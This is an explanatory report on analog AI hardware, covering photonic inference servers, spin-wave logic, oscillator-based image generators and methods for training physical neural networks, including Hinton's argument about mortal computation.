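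UCLA Samueli announced in *Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) that the system used only a fraction of the energy of digital diffusion. This is true of the comparison with 1,000-step digital diffusion, which uses about 230 times as much energy to make a Van Gogh-style picture. Faster digital diffusion of comparable quality uses about 12 times as much, and for digits the system has no clear energy saving. Much of the remaining advantage may come from making the picture in one pass, which a digital network can also learn to do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that conversion would use more energy if a computer had to store or process the pictures, and they consider the system best suited to displays that people look at directly.

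The LightGen chip goes further by generating images entirely with light. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, report that it has millions of photonic neurons.

### Language models in 2026

Lumai, a company that grew out of Oxford research, has run by far the largest models on optical hardware. Its *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced a server, Iris Nova, that runs the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama in real time. The server's optical part does the heavy matrix multiplication using light that travels through open space. Digital processors do what Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* calls "everything else", and a separate memory system stores the attention data.

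Lumai claims up to 90 percent lower energy use than conventional hardware, but the announcement gives no breakdown or accuracy scores. The company's main argument is that doubling the width of a matrix quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the number of lamps, detectors and converters. The argument holds as long as precision can stay low, because longer sums of positive and negative products also need finer converters.

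The saving also applies mainly to prefill, when a model processes the user's text. All the tokens go through together, so each time the machine loads a weight, it uses it in many calculations. When the model generates its answer one token at a time, memory limits the speed, and Lumai recommends other hardware for that stage. An outside test may come soon, since the British research agency ARIA plans to install Lumai's hardware in its Scaling Inference Lab, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.

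The German company Q.ANT ran a diffusion model and a recurrent network on its photonic processor in June 2026 (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*). In November it ran a language model on a photonic processor paired with an AMD graphics processor. The photonic processor calculated Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. Ordinary transformers don't use Fourier transforms, so the benefit depends on how much of a model developers can rewrite to use them. In *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, Peddie (2026) expects commercial systems in the second half of 2027.

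Academic machines are much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted processor with nine inputs and three outputs, or 27 weights. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a 16-by-16 core used to run a four-layer transformer that sorts news stories by topic. The core did the main matrix steps, including those in attention, one block at a time. Like the electronic version, the photonic version mostly confused business stories with science and technology ones, which suggests that these mistakes came from the network rather than the photonic hardware.

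### Photonic machines and the four tests

Iris Nova passes the model-size test, although digital memory holds the model. None of these results passes the test of total energy at equal quality. Lightmatter's measurement leaves out the server, Microsoft's figure is a projection, UCLA's advantage shrinks against a better digital method, and Lumai's claim has no breakdown.

Photonic processors look manageable to build and to load with trained networks. Lightmatter's processor ran existing networks without changes, and Dumé reports that it was made with a standard chip process. Lightelligence also used a standard process for its photonic chip, which solves optimisation problems with a 64-by-64 array and electronic thresholds. Kalinin and colleagues point out that machines like theirs, which add up intensities, don't need light paths matched to a fraction of a wavelength. Their optics still have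 to shrink from a laboratory bench to modules about 4 centimetres across.

Microsoft's own results weigh against the claim that photonic hardware can do something digital hardware in principle cannot. Kalinin and colleagues designed their method for light, but the optical machine handled at most 16 variables at once. A digital simulation of the machine, running on a graphics processor, found the best solutions yet known to two benchmark problems with more than 10,000 variables each.

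### What would change a forecast

A photonic machine could still change forecasts of when general AI will arrive or what it will cost, but it would have to run a model with around 10¹² parameters, process long texts and match the quality of digital chips. At HC1's 1.5 picojoules per parameter, a hard-wired digital machine would use about 1.5 joules per token if every parameter were active. A photonic machine that used 0.15 joules per token, including lasers, converters, memory, host processors and cooling, would be a serious advance.

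If energy were the main limit on computation, such a tenfold saving would equal about two and a half years of growth in AI chips at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year. It would matter most for reinforcement learning, in which models write out huge numbers of attempted solutions, but they write these one token at a time, and Lumai recommends other hardware for that job. A useful first result would be a measurement of the electricity Iris Nova draws from the wall while it runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama from prompt to finished answer, together with the model's test scores on Iris Nova and on a graphics processor.

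## Spin waves and coupled oscillators

A wave-based computer could be much smaller if it used spin waves in magnetic materials instead of light, because spin waves can have far shorter wavelengths. So far, experiments have connected only a few spin-wave computing parts. Coupled oscillators have produced more impressive AI results, but one of them, Unconventional AI's image generator Un-0, runs only as a digital simulation.

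### How a spin wave moves

Electrons in a magnet act like tiny bar magnets, each with a magnetic moment that points in some direction. In a magnetised material, the moments line up. If one is tipped, it circles around its original direction like a leaning top, a motion called precession. It also pulls on its neighbours, which start to circle slightly later and pull on theirs. This spreading precession is a spin wave. No charge has to travel, so the wave avoids the heating that a current causes in a wire.

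Spin waves have frequencies from 1 gigahertz to several terahertz (Wang, Csaba and colleagues, 2023, *Perspective on Nanoscaled Magnonic Networks*). At 10 gigahertz, a spin wave might have a wavelength of 100 nanometres, a tenth that of infrared light in glass. In a cobalt-iron-boron alloy known for fast spin waves, they travel at about 5 kilometres a second. A 10-gigahertz wave in this alloy typically fades to 37 percent of its height in about 4 nanoseconds, after travelling 20 micrometres. Waves last about 40 times longer in yttrium iron garnet, a magnetic crystal, but usually travel more slowly. A signal on a circuit board travels about 30,000 times faster than a spin wave in the alloy, so spin waves are best suited to short distances.

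### Logic by interference

The phase of a spin wave can represent a bit. For example, a wave in step with a reference can mean 0, and a wave half a cycle out of step can mean 1. If two waves meaning 0 and one meaning 1 meet in the same guide with equal heights, the 1 cancels one of the 0s. The remaining wave is in step with the reference, so the output is 0, the majority. Mahmoud, Cucu-Laurenciu and colleagues (2022), in *Would Magnonic Circuits Outperform CMOS Counterparts?*, count 18 transistors in a conventional majority gate. Fixing one input at 0 turns a majority gate into an AND gate.

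This is digital logic, even though waves carry it out, and the idea is old. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, mention the MUSASINO-1, a 1957 Japanese computer built from oscillating circuits whose phases represented bits. To add numbers instead of bits, a designer would vary the heights of the waves, as in the optical weighted sum described earlier.

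Connecting one gate to another is harder. When all three inputs agree, the output wave has a height of 3 instead of 1. If that wave represents 0 and meets two waves of height 1 that both represent 1, the combined wave has a height of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and still represents 0, although the correct majority is 1. Designers therefore need a normaliser after each gate to restore the wave to a standard height.

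### The energy cost of sources and detectors

A spin-wave circuit needs a source, guides, amplifiers and a detector. The usual source is a thin metal antenna whose alternating current tips the magnetic moments beneath it. An antenna can't efficiently produce waves much shorter than its own width, and narrowing it raises its resistance and wastes power. The guides are narrow magnetic strips. Two guides can't simply cross, because a crossing sends waves out along all four arms. The waves fade as they travel, so amplifiers have to strengthen them. The detector converts the wave back into an electrical signal.

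The devices that convert between electrical signals and spin waves, called transducers, can use most of the energy. Mahmoud and colleagues asked how little power each one would have to draw for a spin-wave circuit to beat a conventional one. Their test case was a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, which takes 1.03 nanoseconds and 2.67 femtojoules with ordinary 7-nanometre transistors. They assumed that waves travel without using energy and that each transducer switches on for only 0.42 nanoseconds:

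| Spin-wave design | Transducers | Delay | Maximum power per transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates connected directly (ideal) | 98 | 1.9 ns | 65 nW |
| Normalisers between gates | 1,040 | 14.3 ns | 6 nW |
| Normalisers and electrical conversion | 262 | 20 ns | 24 nW |
| Normalisers, splitters and amplifiers | 203 | 24.3 ns | 31 nW |

The first design can't be built because it doesn't account for unequal wave heights. The last design would be about 24 times slower than the conventional circuit even if its transducers met the 31-nanowatt limit. If the transducers had to stay on for the whole calculation, the limit would fall to 0.54 nanowatts.

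Today's antennas use far too much power, so researchers mostly hope to use magnetoelectric cells, which would create spin waves with a voltage instead of a current. Nobody had demonstrated one when Mahmoud and colleagues wrote. *Fanout of 2 Triangle Shape Spin Wave Logic Gates* (2020) assumes that each cell would draw 34.4 nanowatts. At that power, the fourth adder would use about 2.9 femtojoules, slightly more than the conventional one.

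Larger circuits look more promising because they do more computation between conversions. *An Introduction to Spin Wave Computing* (2020) estimates that hybrid circuits would save power on large multipliers and dividers but have little or no advantage on smaller adders, though it notes that its assumptions are not fully realistic. The large multiplier in that comparison handles 64-bit numbers, while AI chips often work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

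### A neuron made of spin waves

Spin waves have an advantage over light for neural networks because strong spin waves change how the material responds. As the magnetic moments tip further, their natural precession frequency shifts. This shift can provide the nonlinear step that optical designers often leave to electronics.

David Breitbach and colleagues used the effect to build what they call an all-magnonic neuron (a magnon is the smallest unit of a spin wave). They put three antennas on a garnet film 56 nanometres thick, each acting as one neuron. An antenna driven slightly off the film's natural frequency produces little until incoming waves shift that frequency to match the antenna's. The antenna then sends out a strong wave that can trigger the next neuron. The neuron also has a fading memory, so several weak signals in quick succession can together trigger it.

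The experiment connected up to three neurons, which could add up inputs and trigger one another, but it did not classify anything. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *All-magnonic Neurons Enable Analog Neural Networks with Tunable Fading Memory*, the reported 97 percent accuracy on handwritten digits came from a simulated network whose units copied the measured response. Connecting working neurons is still progress, since Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had built a spin-wave circuit of even two units that could drive further units. The neurons don't need separate amplifiers, but each needs its own microwave current, so the antennas still use energy.

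### Reservoir computing

A magnet a few micrometres across can hold many spin waves that interact without wiring, but engineers can't easily adjust one interaction without changing others. Reservoir computing avoids this problem by leaving the physical system untrained. Inputs disturb the system, detectors record its response, and training adjusts only the weights used to sum the recorded signals.

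An untrained reservoir can help with a task such as reporting whether the latest input bit differs from the previous one. No weighted sum of the two bits can do this for every combination. But if the reservoir retains the previous bit and its nonlinearity also produces the product of the two, the sum (latest + previous − 2 × product) is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Training only has to find the weights 1, 1 and −2.

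Researchers at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) have built reservoirs in which spin waves interfere in yttrium iron garnet and several antennas record the result. Magnetic oscillators have also done simple recognition tasks. *2D mutually synchronised spin Hall nano-oscillator arrays for neuromorphic computing*, by Zahedinejad, Awad and colleagues, cites an experiment in which four synchronised oscillators recognised spoken vowels. These devices did perform computations, but a reservoir's internal connections are not trained, and language models depend on training theirs.

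### 105,000 magnetic oscillators in step

IIT Bhubaneswar (2026) announced in July that an international team had synchronised more than 100,000 magnetic oscillators within 45 nanoseconds. The team used spin Hall nano-oscillators, which are pinch points in a magnetic film on top of a layer of heavy metal. A current through the metal sends electrons with one direction of spin into the film, where they keep the magnetic moments precessing. Spin waves travelling between neighbouring oscillators synchronise them.

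*Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators* (Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2025) describes an array of 105,000 constrictions, each 10 nanometres wide, at a spacing of 24 nanometres. The array measures about 4 by 17 micrometres. The previous record was 64 synchronised oscillators.

Synchronisation slows very little as the array grows. Åkerman, in *Nanosecond phase ordering in ultra-large arrays*, reports that 100 oscillators synchronise in 12 nanoseconds and 105,000 in 45, and describes the growth as logarithmic. Each tenfold increase adds about 11 nanoseconds, so a million oscillators might take about 56.

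The array did not compute anything, and Åkerman said in Shaastra's *In sync with the future* (2026) that "these arrays are not yet computers." When every oscillator has the same phase, the array holds little more information than a single oscillator. To compute, it would have to settle into different patterns for different problems, which requires programmable couplings. Åkerman's group has controlled the sign and phase of couplings between oscillators in a separate experiment, but has not done so across the large array.

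Reading out the individual phases would also be difficult. The array consumes about 80 milliwatts, judging by the resistances and currents that Behera and colleagues report, but its microwave output reaches only about 4 nanowatts, some 20 million times less. That output also combines the signals of all the oscillators, while a computer would need to measure each one's phase separately.

### The Kuramoto equation

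The standard description of coupled oscillators is the Kuramoto equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, and ωᵢ is its natural frequency, the rate at which it would oscillate without coupling. The coupling Kᵢⱼ sets how strongly oscillator j affects oscillator i. A positive coupling draws their phases together, and a negative one pushes them apart.

Suppose two oscillators have the same natural frequency and start a quarter of a cycle apart, or 90 degrees. At each step, let each move towards the other by 14.3 degrees times the sine of their difference. The sine of 90 degrees is 1, so both move 14.3 degrees and the difference falls to 61. The sine of 61 degrees is 0.88, so both then move 12.6 degrees. With a negative coupling of the same strength, they move apart instead:

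| Step | Difference, positive coupling | Difference, negative coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 61° | 119° |
| 2 | 36° | 144° |
| 3 | 19° | 161° |
| 4 | 10° | 170° |

Oscillators with different natural frequencies can also lock together. If one gains 14.3 degrees on the other at each step, they settle 30 degrees apart, where their pull on each other cancels the gain. If it gains more than 28.6 degrees, even the strongest pull can't cancel the gain, and they drift.

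Three oscillators that all repel one another can't each be opposite in phase to both of the others, so they settle 120 degrees apart. Larger networks also settle into a compromise between their couplings. With thousands of oscillators and well-chosen couplings, the final pattern of phases can represent the answer to a problem.

### Un-0

Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes a model that generates images with such a network. Its main oscillators start at random phases, so it can make many different pictures of the same thing. A smaller group represents the requested category, such as a daisy, and pulls the main group towards a suitable pattern. The main group has no effect on the smaller one. After a fixed time, the program records all the phases and passes them to a decoder, a small conventional neural network that turns them into coloured pixels.

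Un-0 mainly learns how strong its couplings should be. In the two-oscillator example, making the positive coupling 10 percent stronger would reduce the final difference from 10 degrees to 7. If 7 degrees gave a better picture, training would strengthen the coupling. In a simulated network, backpropagation can calculate such effects for all the couplings at once. Other researchers have proposed training rules that need only local information. Cai and Lee (2025) proposed one in *OscNet* and tested it in simulation.

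On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, Un-0 achieved a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.74 with 16,384 oscillators. FID is the score used earlier to compare image generators, and lower is better. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, this result is comparable to those of early generators such as Google's BigGAN. But the best conventional generators had scored below 2 on this benchmark by 2022. Unconventional AI acknowledges that conventional methods still produce better images and use their parameters more efficiently.

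More oscillators help. A version of Un-0 with 6,656 oscillators scored 8.41, and the larger version, which has about six times as many couplings, improved on that by 1.67 points.

Digital processors simulated every oscillator in Un-0, so the work does not measure the thousandfold energy saving the company is aiming for. It does show that the Kuramoto equation can generate recognisable images, which is a reason to build the chip.

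### What the decoder contributes

Some of the image quality comes from the conventional decoder. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, tested this with their own simulated network of 4,096 oscillators on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Trained couplings and decoder | 5.41 |
| Random couplings, trained decoder | 10.02 |
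| Trained decoder without oscillators | 10.14 |

Trained couplings nearly halved the score, so the oscillators contributed. Untrained couplings, as in a reservoir, barely improved on having no oscillators. Un-0 scored 8.86 with 4,096 oscillators, only a little better than the decoder alone in this experiment, but the comparison is rough because the two models used different training methods. At this size, the decoder has about 12 percent of Un-0's parameters.

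The decoder matters even more for energy use. Sun and colleagues project from circuit simulations that a related network whose units hold voltages instead of phases would use about 0.11 microjoules per image. A decoder on specialised analog hardware would bring the total to 5.9 microjoules. The decoder would use about 98 percent of that, so making the physical network more efficient would save almost nothing. If the decoder ran on an ordinary graphics processor, the total would rise to millijoules. Sun and colleagues report that this would still be far less than most conventional generators use, but some of that saving comes from the decoder's small size.

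An oscillator network can also need more conventional weights to encode its input than it has couplings between oscillators. *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) describes a 74-oscillator model that classifies small images. The model has 2,656 couplings, but it needs 50,176 weights to turn each image's 784 pixels into signals for the oscillators.

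### Wiring a million oscillators

Matching the 10¹² parameters of a large language model would take 10¹² couplings. That would require a million oscillators that all act on one another, or about 1.4 million if each pair shared one coupling for both directions. The largest version of Un-0 has about 270 million couplings among its main oscillators, nearly 4,000 times fewer.

At the magnetic array's 24-nanometre spacing, a million oscillators would fit in a square 24 micrometres across. The couplings would need far more space: even if each programmable coupling took up only one square micrometre, 10¹² of them would cover a square metre. The magnetic array avoids this only because its oscillators act mainly on their neighbours. It has about 210,000 links between adjacent oscillators, compared with 5.5 billion possible pairs.

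Long wires would also disturb the phases. A wire with a million couplings spaced one micrometre apart would be a metre long, and a signal would take about 7 nanoseconds to cross it. During that delay, an oscillator at 26 gigahertz, the frequency of one of Behera and colleagues' arrays, would complete more than 170 cycles. At 1 megahertz the delay would shift the phase by only about 2 degrees, but the oscillator would run 26,000 times slower.

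Splitting the network into smaller ones would make the wiring much easier. Ten thousand networks of 10,000 oscillators each would also have 10¹² couplings in total. At the same density, each network would fit on a square centimetre of silicon, with wires about a centimetre long. Language models already divide their weights among many matrices, so they might not need one giant network. But the smaller networks would have to exchange data, and nobody has shown that networks of oscillators can do what the layers of a large language model do.

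### Oscillators in hardware

Existing chips are much smaller than Un-0. Sun and colleagues cite one with 1,968 oscillators, built to solve optimisation problems, and another with 48 oscillators that all connect to one another. Neither is close to the size a language model needs, so oscillator hardware does not yet pass the first of the four tests. It doesn't pass the energy test either, because the savings for image generation are projections and the spin-wave adder depends on transducers that nobody had demonstrated.

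Oscillators made from ordinary transistors, which Unconventional AI hopes to use, look manageable to manufacture. They may not need very precise couplings, since image quality did not suffer when Sun and colleagues simulated their Kuramoto network with 5-bit couplings and random errors of 5 percent. However, Un-0 has to change some of its couplings whenever the user asks for a different kind of image, which could be slow on physical hardware. Sun and colleagues avoid this by adjusting one signal per oscillator and leaving the couplings fixed. The magnetic arrays are further from mass production because Behera and colleagues drew the constrictions with an electron beam, which is slow.

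Un-0 can't pass the test of principle, because it is a digital simulation. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti argue on theoretical grounds that continuous machines such as oscillators escape the limits that complexity theory places on digital ones. They have in mind problems such as finding the best of an enormous number of routes, for which nobody knows an efficient digital method. But oscillators may settle into a low-energy pattern that isn't the best one, just as a ball can come to rest in a hollow halfway down a hill.

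The theorem of Bournez and colleagues also weighs against this argument. The Kuramoto equation contains only sums and products if the sine and cosine of each phase are treated as separate variables, so the theorem covers it. If an ideal oscillator network could solve such a problem along a curve of polynomial length, a digital computer could solve it in polynomial time.

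## How physical machines learn and whether their learning can be copied

Analog hardware is much harder to train than to run. To run a trained network, a device only has to carry signals from input to output. Training with backpropagation also requires the value each layer produced, the slope of each nonlinear step (how much a small change in input changes its output), and the weights of every layer in reverse order. A digital computer has all of these in memory. Engineers would have to measure them on an analog device, and measurements from one device don't quite hold for the next.

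### A gradient for the wrong machine

Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second. The input is 1, the weights are set to 2 and 3, and the correct answer is 6.2. An idealised model of the network outputs 6, so its output minus the correct answer is −0.2. Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. For the first weight, it multiplies this difference by the second weight, giving −0.2 × 3 = −0.6. For the second, it multiplies the difference by the signal reaching that weight, giving −0.2 × 2 = −0.4. Both results are negative, so training raises both weights.

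But on the real device, the first weight is 0.1 higher than its setting. The device outputs 2.1 × 3 = 6.3, which is 0.1 too high. The correct gradient is 0.3 for the first weight and 0.21 for the second, so both weights should fall. The 5 percent error in one weight has reversed the direction of training. If training continues until the idealised model outputs 6.2, the device will output about 6.5, which is further from the answer than the 6.3 it started with.

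Deep networks add a second problem, because the model's errors can multiply as corrections pass back through the layers. If every weight in a chain of 30 is 5 percent higher than the model assumes, the model's correction for the first weight will be less than a quarter of the right size, even if the output is measured correctly. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel.

### Training digitally and transferring the weights

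The simplest way to train a physical machine is to train a digital simulation of it and copy the finished weights to the hardware. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reports that an approximate simulation with added random noise is often good enough if the hardware has no strong nonlinearity or serious defects. The noise-tolerant language models described earlier learned in a similar way. The largest digitally trained model run on analog hardware so far is the 70-billion-parameter Llama on Lumai's optical server, although digital memory holds its weights.

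Accurate simulation is harder when the hardware's physics is complicated, and simulating waves on a fine grid takes a lot of computation. Fischer and colleagues say that engineers typically also have to calibrate the simulation to each fabricated device. Some wave hardware may be easier to model. *Expressivity of Programmable-Metasurface-Based Physical Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network made from a cavity in which waves reflect off a surface with adjustable elements. The researchers get the cavity's fixed properties from a full wave simulation, then use a simpler digital model to train the adjustable elements in 1,000 rounds. They expect to get an accurate model of a real cavity too, because others have estimated such models from measurements.

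This method can't make training more efficient, however accurate the simulation is. Momeni and colleagues expect it to be much less efficient than training an ordinary digital network, because the computer also has to simulate the hardware.

### Physics-aware training

*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) introduced a compromise in which the signal goes forward through the real device and a digital model sends the measured error backward. The team included all four physicists who later proposed the glass models.

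In the two-weight example, the device outputs 6.3, so the measured error is 0.1. The digital model still uses weights of 2 and 3, which gives a gradient of 0.3 and 0.2. The correct gradient is 0.3 and 0.21, so both weights now move the right way, and training stops only when the real output reaches 6.2. The model only has to get the direction roughly right, which is much easier than predicting the output exactly.

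The team trained optical, mechanical and electrical systems this way. Momeni and colleagues also describe a later optical network with 10,000 parameters, about one seven-millionth the size of the Llama model.

Physics-aware training also leaves most of the computation to digital hardware. The backward pass of an ordinary network takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so even if the device did the entire forward pass, the digital computer would still do about two thirds of the total. Each update also requires writing new weights to the device, which can be slow and, in memristors, causes wear.

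### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation uses the device's own physics to carry the error backward. It suits systems that settle into a low-energy state, such as a set of connected springs.

The two-weight device could be built from springs. One spring pulls a middle slider towards the input times the first weight, which is really 2.1. Another pulls an output slider towards three times the middle slider's position. Left alone, the sliders settle at 2.1 and 6.3, which is the free state. The trainer then adds a spring with a hundredth of the stiffness, which pulls the output towards the correct answer, 6.2. The sliders settle into a slightly different, nudged state:

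| State | Middle slider | Output slider |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.1000 | 6.3000 |
| Nudged | 2.0973 | 6.2909 |

The nudge at the output also moved the middle slider by 0.0027. Dividing this by the nudge's strength, 0.01, gives a gradient of 0.27 for the first weight, close to the correct 0.3. For the second weight, the output slider is now 0.0009 below three times the middle slider's position. Dividing that gap by 0.01 and multiplying by 2.1 gives a gradient of 0.19, compared with the correct 0.21. Both weights should therefore fall. Working this out didn't require knowing that the first weight was faulty, and each calculation uses only quantities found at the two ends of the connection.

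These movements are hard to measure because they are so small. Detecting a shift of 0.0027 in 2.1 requires a precision of about one part in 800, or nearly 10 bits. A nudge ten times as strong would move the middle slider by 0.015, which is easier to detect, but the calculated gradient would be only half the right size.

The machine also has to store the free state while it settles into the nudged one. Momeni and colleagues describe two experiments that used external memory, one on memristor arrays and the other on a D-Wave machine, which uses superconducting circuits to find low-energy states. The D-Wave machine learned to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as software. Other prototypes avoid the memory by building two copies of a resistor network, one free and one nudged, but any mismatch between the copies looks like a training signal.

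Far larger networks have learned this way in simulation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23 percent of test pictures, compared with 12.2 percent after training with backpropagation. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the next, and the network's energy is the total squared prediction error, as in the spring example. Kerjan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles to building larger physical versions may come from the hardware rather than from equilibrium propagation itself. Their result supports this, but it doesn't overcome the hardware obstacles, because noise in a physical network would hide tiny shifts that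 a simulation can detect.

### Sending the error back as a wave

Some hardware works equally well in both directions. Voltages applied to the columns of a memristor array produce currents in its rows that give the reversed weighted sums backpropagation needs. In a photonic mesh, light carrying the error can travel backward and interfere with a copy of the original light. Detectors inside the mesh can then measure the gradient from this interference. The photonic method works properly only if the mesh loses no light or loses it evenly. Most versions also use digital electronics to compute the nonlinear steps and their slopes.

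Hamiltonian echo backpropagation would not even need the detectors. One wave carries the signal and another carries the weights, and they interact in a nonlinear material. The trainer adds the error to the signal wave, then reverses both waves in time so that they retrace their paths. By the time they return to the start, the wave that carries the weights has changed in the direction that reduces the error. The method requires a system that ideally loses no energy, but real materials absorb some of every wave.

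Momeni and colleagues say methods that get the gradient from physics could use 10,000 times less energy than training on graphics processors. To reach that figure, the hardware would have to work without the digital processing and external memory that most experiments still use.

### Learning without a backward pass

The most direct alternative is trial and error. Raising the first weight's setting by 0.01 raises the device's output from 6.3 to 6.33, so that weight should be lowered. This method needs no model, but it takes a separate run for every weight. A machine with 10¹² weights that made 17,000 runs a second would need nearly two years for a single update. Randomly changing all the weights at once takes only a few runs per update, but it makes each weight's effect hard to separate from the others, so training needs many more updates.

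Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections instead of the forward weights. It can still work because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random connections. But it usually lowers accuracy, especially in some common types of network.

In local learning, each layer has its own training objective, so no error signal has to travel between layers. For example, a layer might receive a picture of a 7 with the label "7" and then the same picture with the label "4", and training makes its two responses more different. Researchers have trained small acoustic, microwave and optical networks with a method like this. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) proposes a local method that avoids such paired measurements. Momeni and colleagues consider it far from clear that local learning can match backpropagation beyond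 small laboratory demonstrations.

### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce backpropagation and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks analog machines could be extremely efficient but expects digital ones to learn far more. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he says computers are digital because people wanted machines that would do exactly as instructed, so every machine had to run the same program in the same way. That takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.

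A machine that learns doesn't need to be identical to any other machine. It could use cheap, low-power analog parts and learn to exploit the particular way its own parts behave, as a brain does. Hinton suggests that this may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts, in a passage that Wright and colleagues quote in their proposal for glass models.

But the learned weights would then suit only one machine. If a device adds 0.1 to a weight that should be 2, training will set the weight to 1.9, which would be wrong on a device without that fault. A network might also depend on effects nobody has identified, as did the evolved circuit at Sussex, which got worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. When the hardware fails, its knowledge is lost, so Hinton calls this mortal computation. A new machine can learn to imitate the old one's outputs while the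 old one still works, but he describes this as slow and painful.

Digital weights, by contrast, can move to a new chip when an old one fails. Thousands of identical copies of a model can also learn from different data and average their weight changes. Hinton adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning method found so far for analog hardware. He concludes that big digital systems probably learn far more effectively than brains do, even though brains use so little energy.

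This is a strong argument that digital scaling will reach general AI first. It doesn't depend on any limit to what a trained analog machine could do.

### Sharing weights and teaching by example

Suppose one weight in a network is 2 in both of its digital copies. Backpropagation raises this weight by 0.3 in the copy that processes chemistry texts and lowers it by 0.1 in the copy that processes legal texts. Averaging the changes gives both copies a weight of 2.1, so each benefits from texts it never processed.

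Developers already train large models this way, which greatly shortens training. A single machine that processed 17,000 tokens a second would need almost 19 years to get through 10 trillion tokens. With 10,000 copies, the number Hinton used as an example in On the Media's *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the work would take about 16 hours if the copies lost no time exchanging their changes. A mortal machine's weights can't be copied, so it could not divide the work this way and would train more slowly, and what it had learned could be lost.

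Averaging fails if the machines have organised their knowledge differently. If the first unit in one network detects edges and the second detects colours, while another network has them the other way round, the averaged units will do neither job well.

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. By comparison, a 20-token sentence carries about 56 bits, based on the loss of 1.94 calculated earlier for Chinchilla, which corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token. At two tokens per word, someone speaking 200 words a minute nonstop would take about 1,700 years to convey a trillion bits.

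That comparison exaggerates the difference in learning. Copies that have processed similar texts will propose similar changes, so many of the bits they exchange are redundant. Hinton's own estimates suggest this too. In a 2025 lecture summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said that digital networks share information millions of times more efficiently than people but that chatbots know only thousands of times more than any one person.

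A machine can also teach another by sharing the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. If it gives a picture a 70 percent chance of showing a cat, 25 percent a lynx and 5 percent a dog, the student also learns which animals look alike. Büchel and colleagues used this kind of teaching to adapt Phi-3-mini to analog noise, and it took 20 billion tokens even though the student began with the teacher's weights. One machine processing 17,000 tokens a second would need about two weeks to get through them. Copying the model's 3.8 billion parameters digitally, at one byte each, takes a few seconds over a fast connection. But a thousand students could learn from the same recorded answers at the same time.

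### Ways to preserve what an analog machine has learned

Engineers could make the devices nearly identical. The adapted Phi-3-mini tolerates weight errors of 2 to 3 percent, so one set of weights should work on any device within that range and could be saved in a digital file. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) concerns a more ambitious kind of copying, between different physical platforms. Engineers could also average weight changes across sufficiently similar devices, since physics-aware training shows that a roughly correct gradient is often enough. But tight tolerances bring back some of the manufacturing cost that Hinton hoped to avoid, and they leave fewer quirks for the network to exploit.

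A short recalibration could correct the remaining differences. Besides the small digital networks mentioned earlier, Wright and colleagues suggest making a small fraction of the device's own parameters adjustable. If every device has the same fault, engineers have to train the correction only once. Otherwise, they have to train it for each device, and the total amount of training depends on how short each recalibration is. Recalibrating 10,000 devices with 20 billion tokens each would take 200 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as a large model's original training run. With 20 million tokens each, it would take 2 percent as many as that run.

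Factories could also mass-produce fixed models from a digitally stored design. Losing one device would then not matter, although none could learn much after leaving the factory. Wright and colleagues see a use for the variation between devices. If three devices were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority answer would be right about 90 percent of the time. Devices built from the same design would share many mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

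All three remedies keep a digital record of what an analog machine should do, so its learning depends less on the survival of the original hardware. They work best for a network that a digital computer has already trained.

### Whether analog hardware could replace digital training

Momeni and colleagues say that an ideal training method would need no mathematical model of the hardware, use less time and energy than digital training, and tolerate noise, drift and differences between devices. They found no method that met all these requirements, or even one of them perfectly. In the version of their review published in Nature, *Training of physical neural networks* (2025), they still describe the machines as confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

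Learning on the device may become useful sooner in sensors and small robots, which have little power to spare and may have to adapt within hours or minutes. Momeni and colleagues describe a phase-change memory that learned new categories by programming unused devices, which left the old categories intact. A sensor or robot that learns this way could be worth building even if its learning couldn't be copied to thousands of others.

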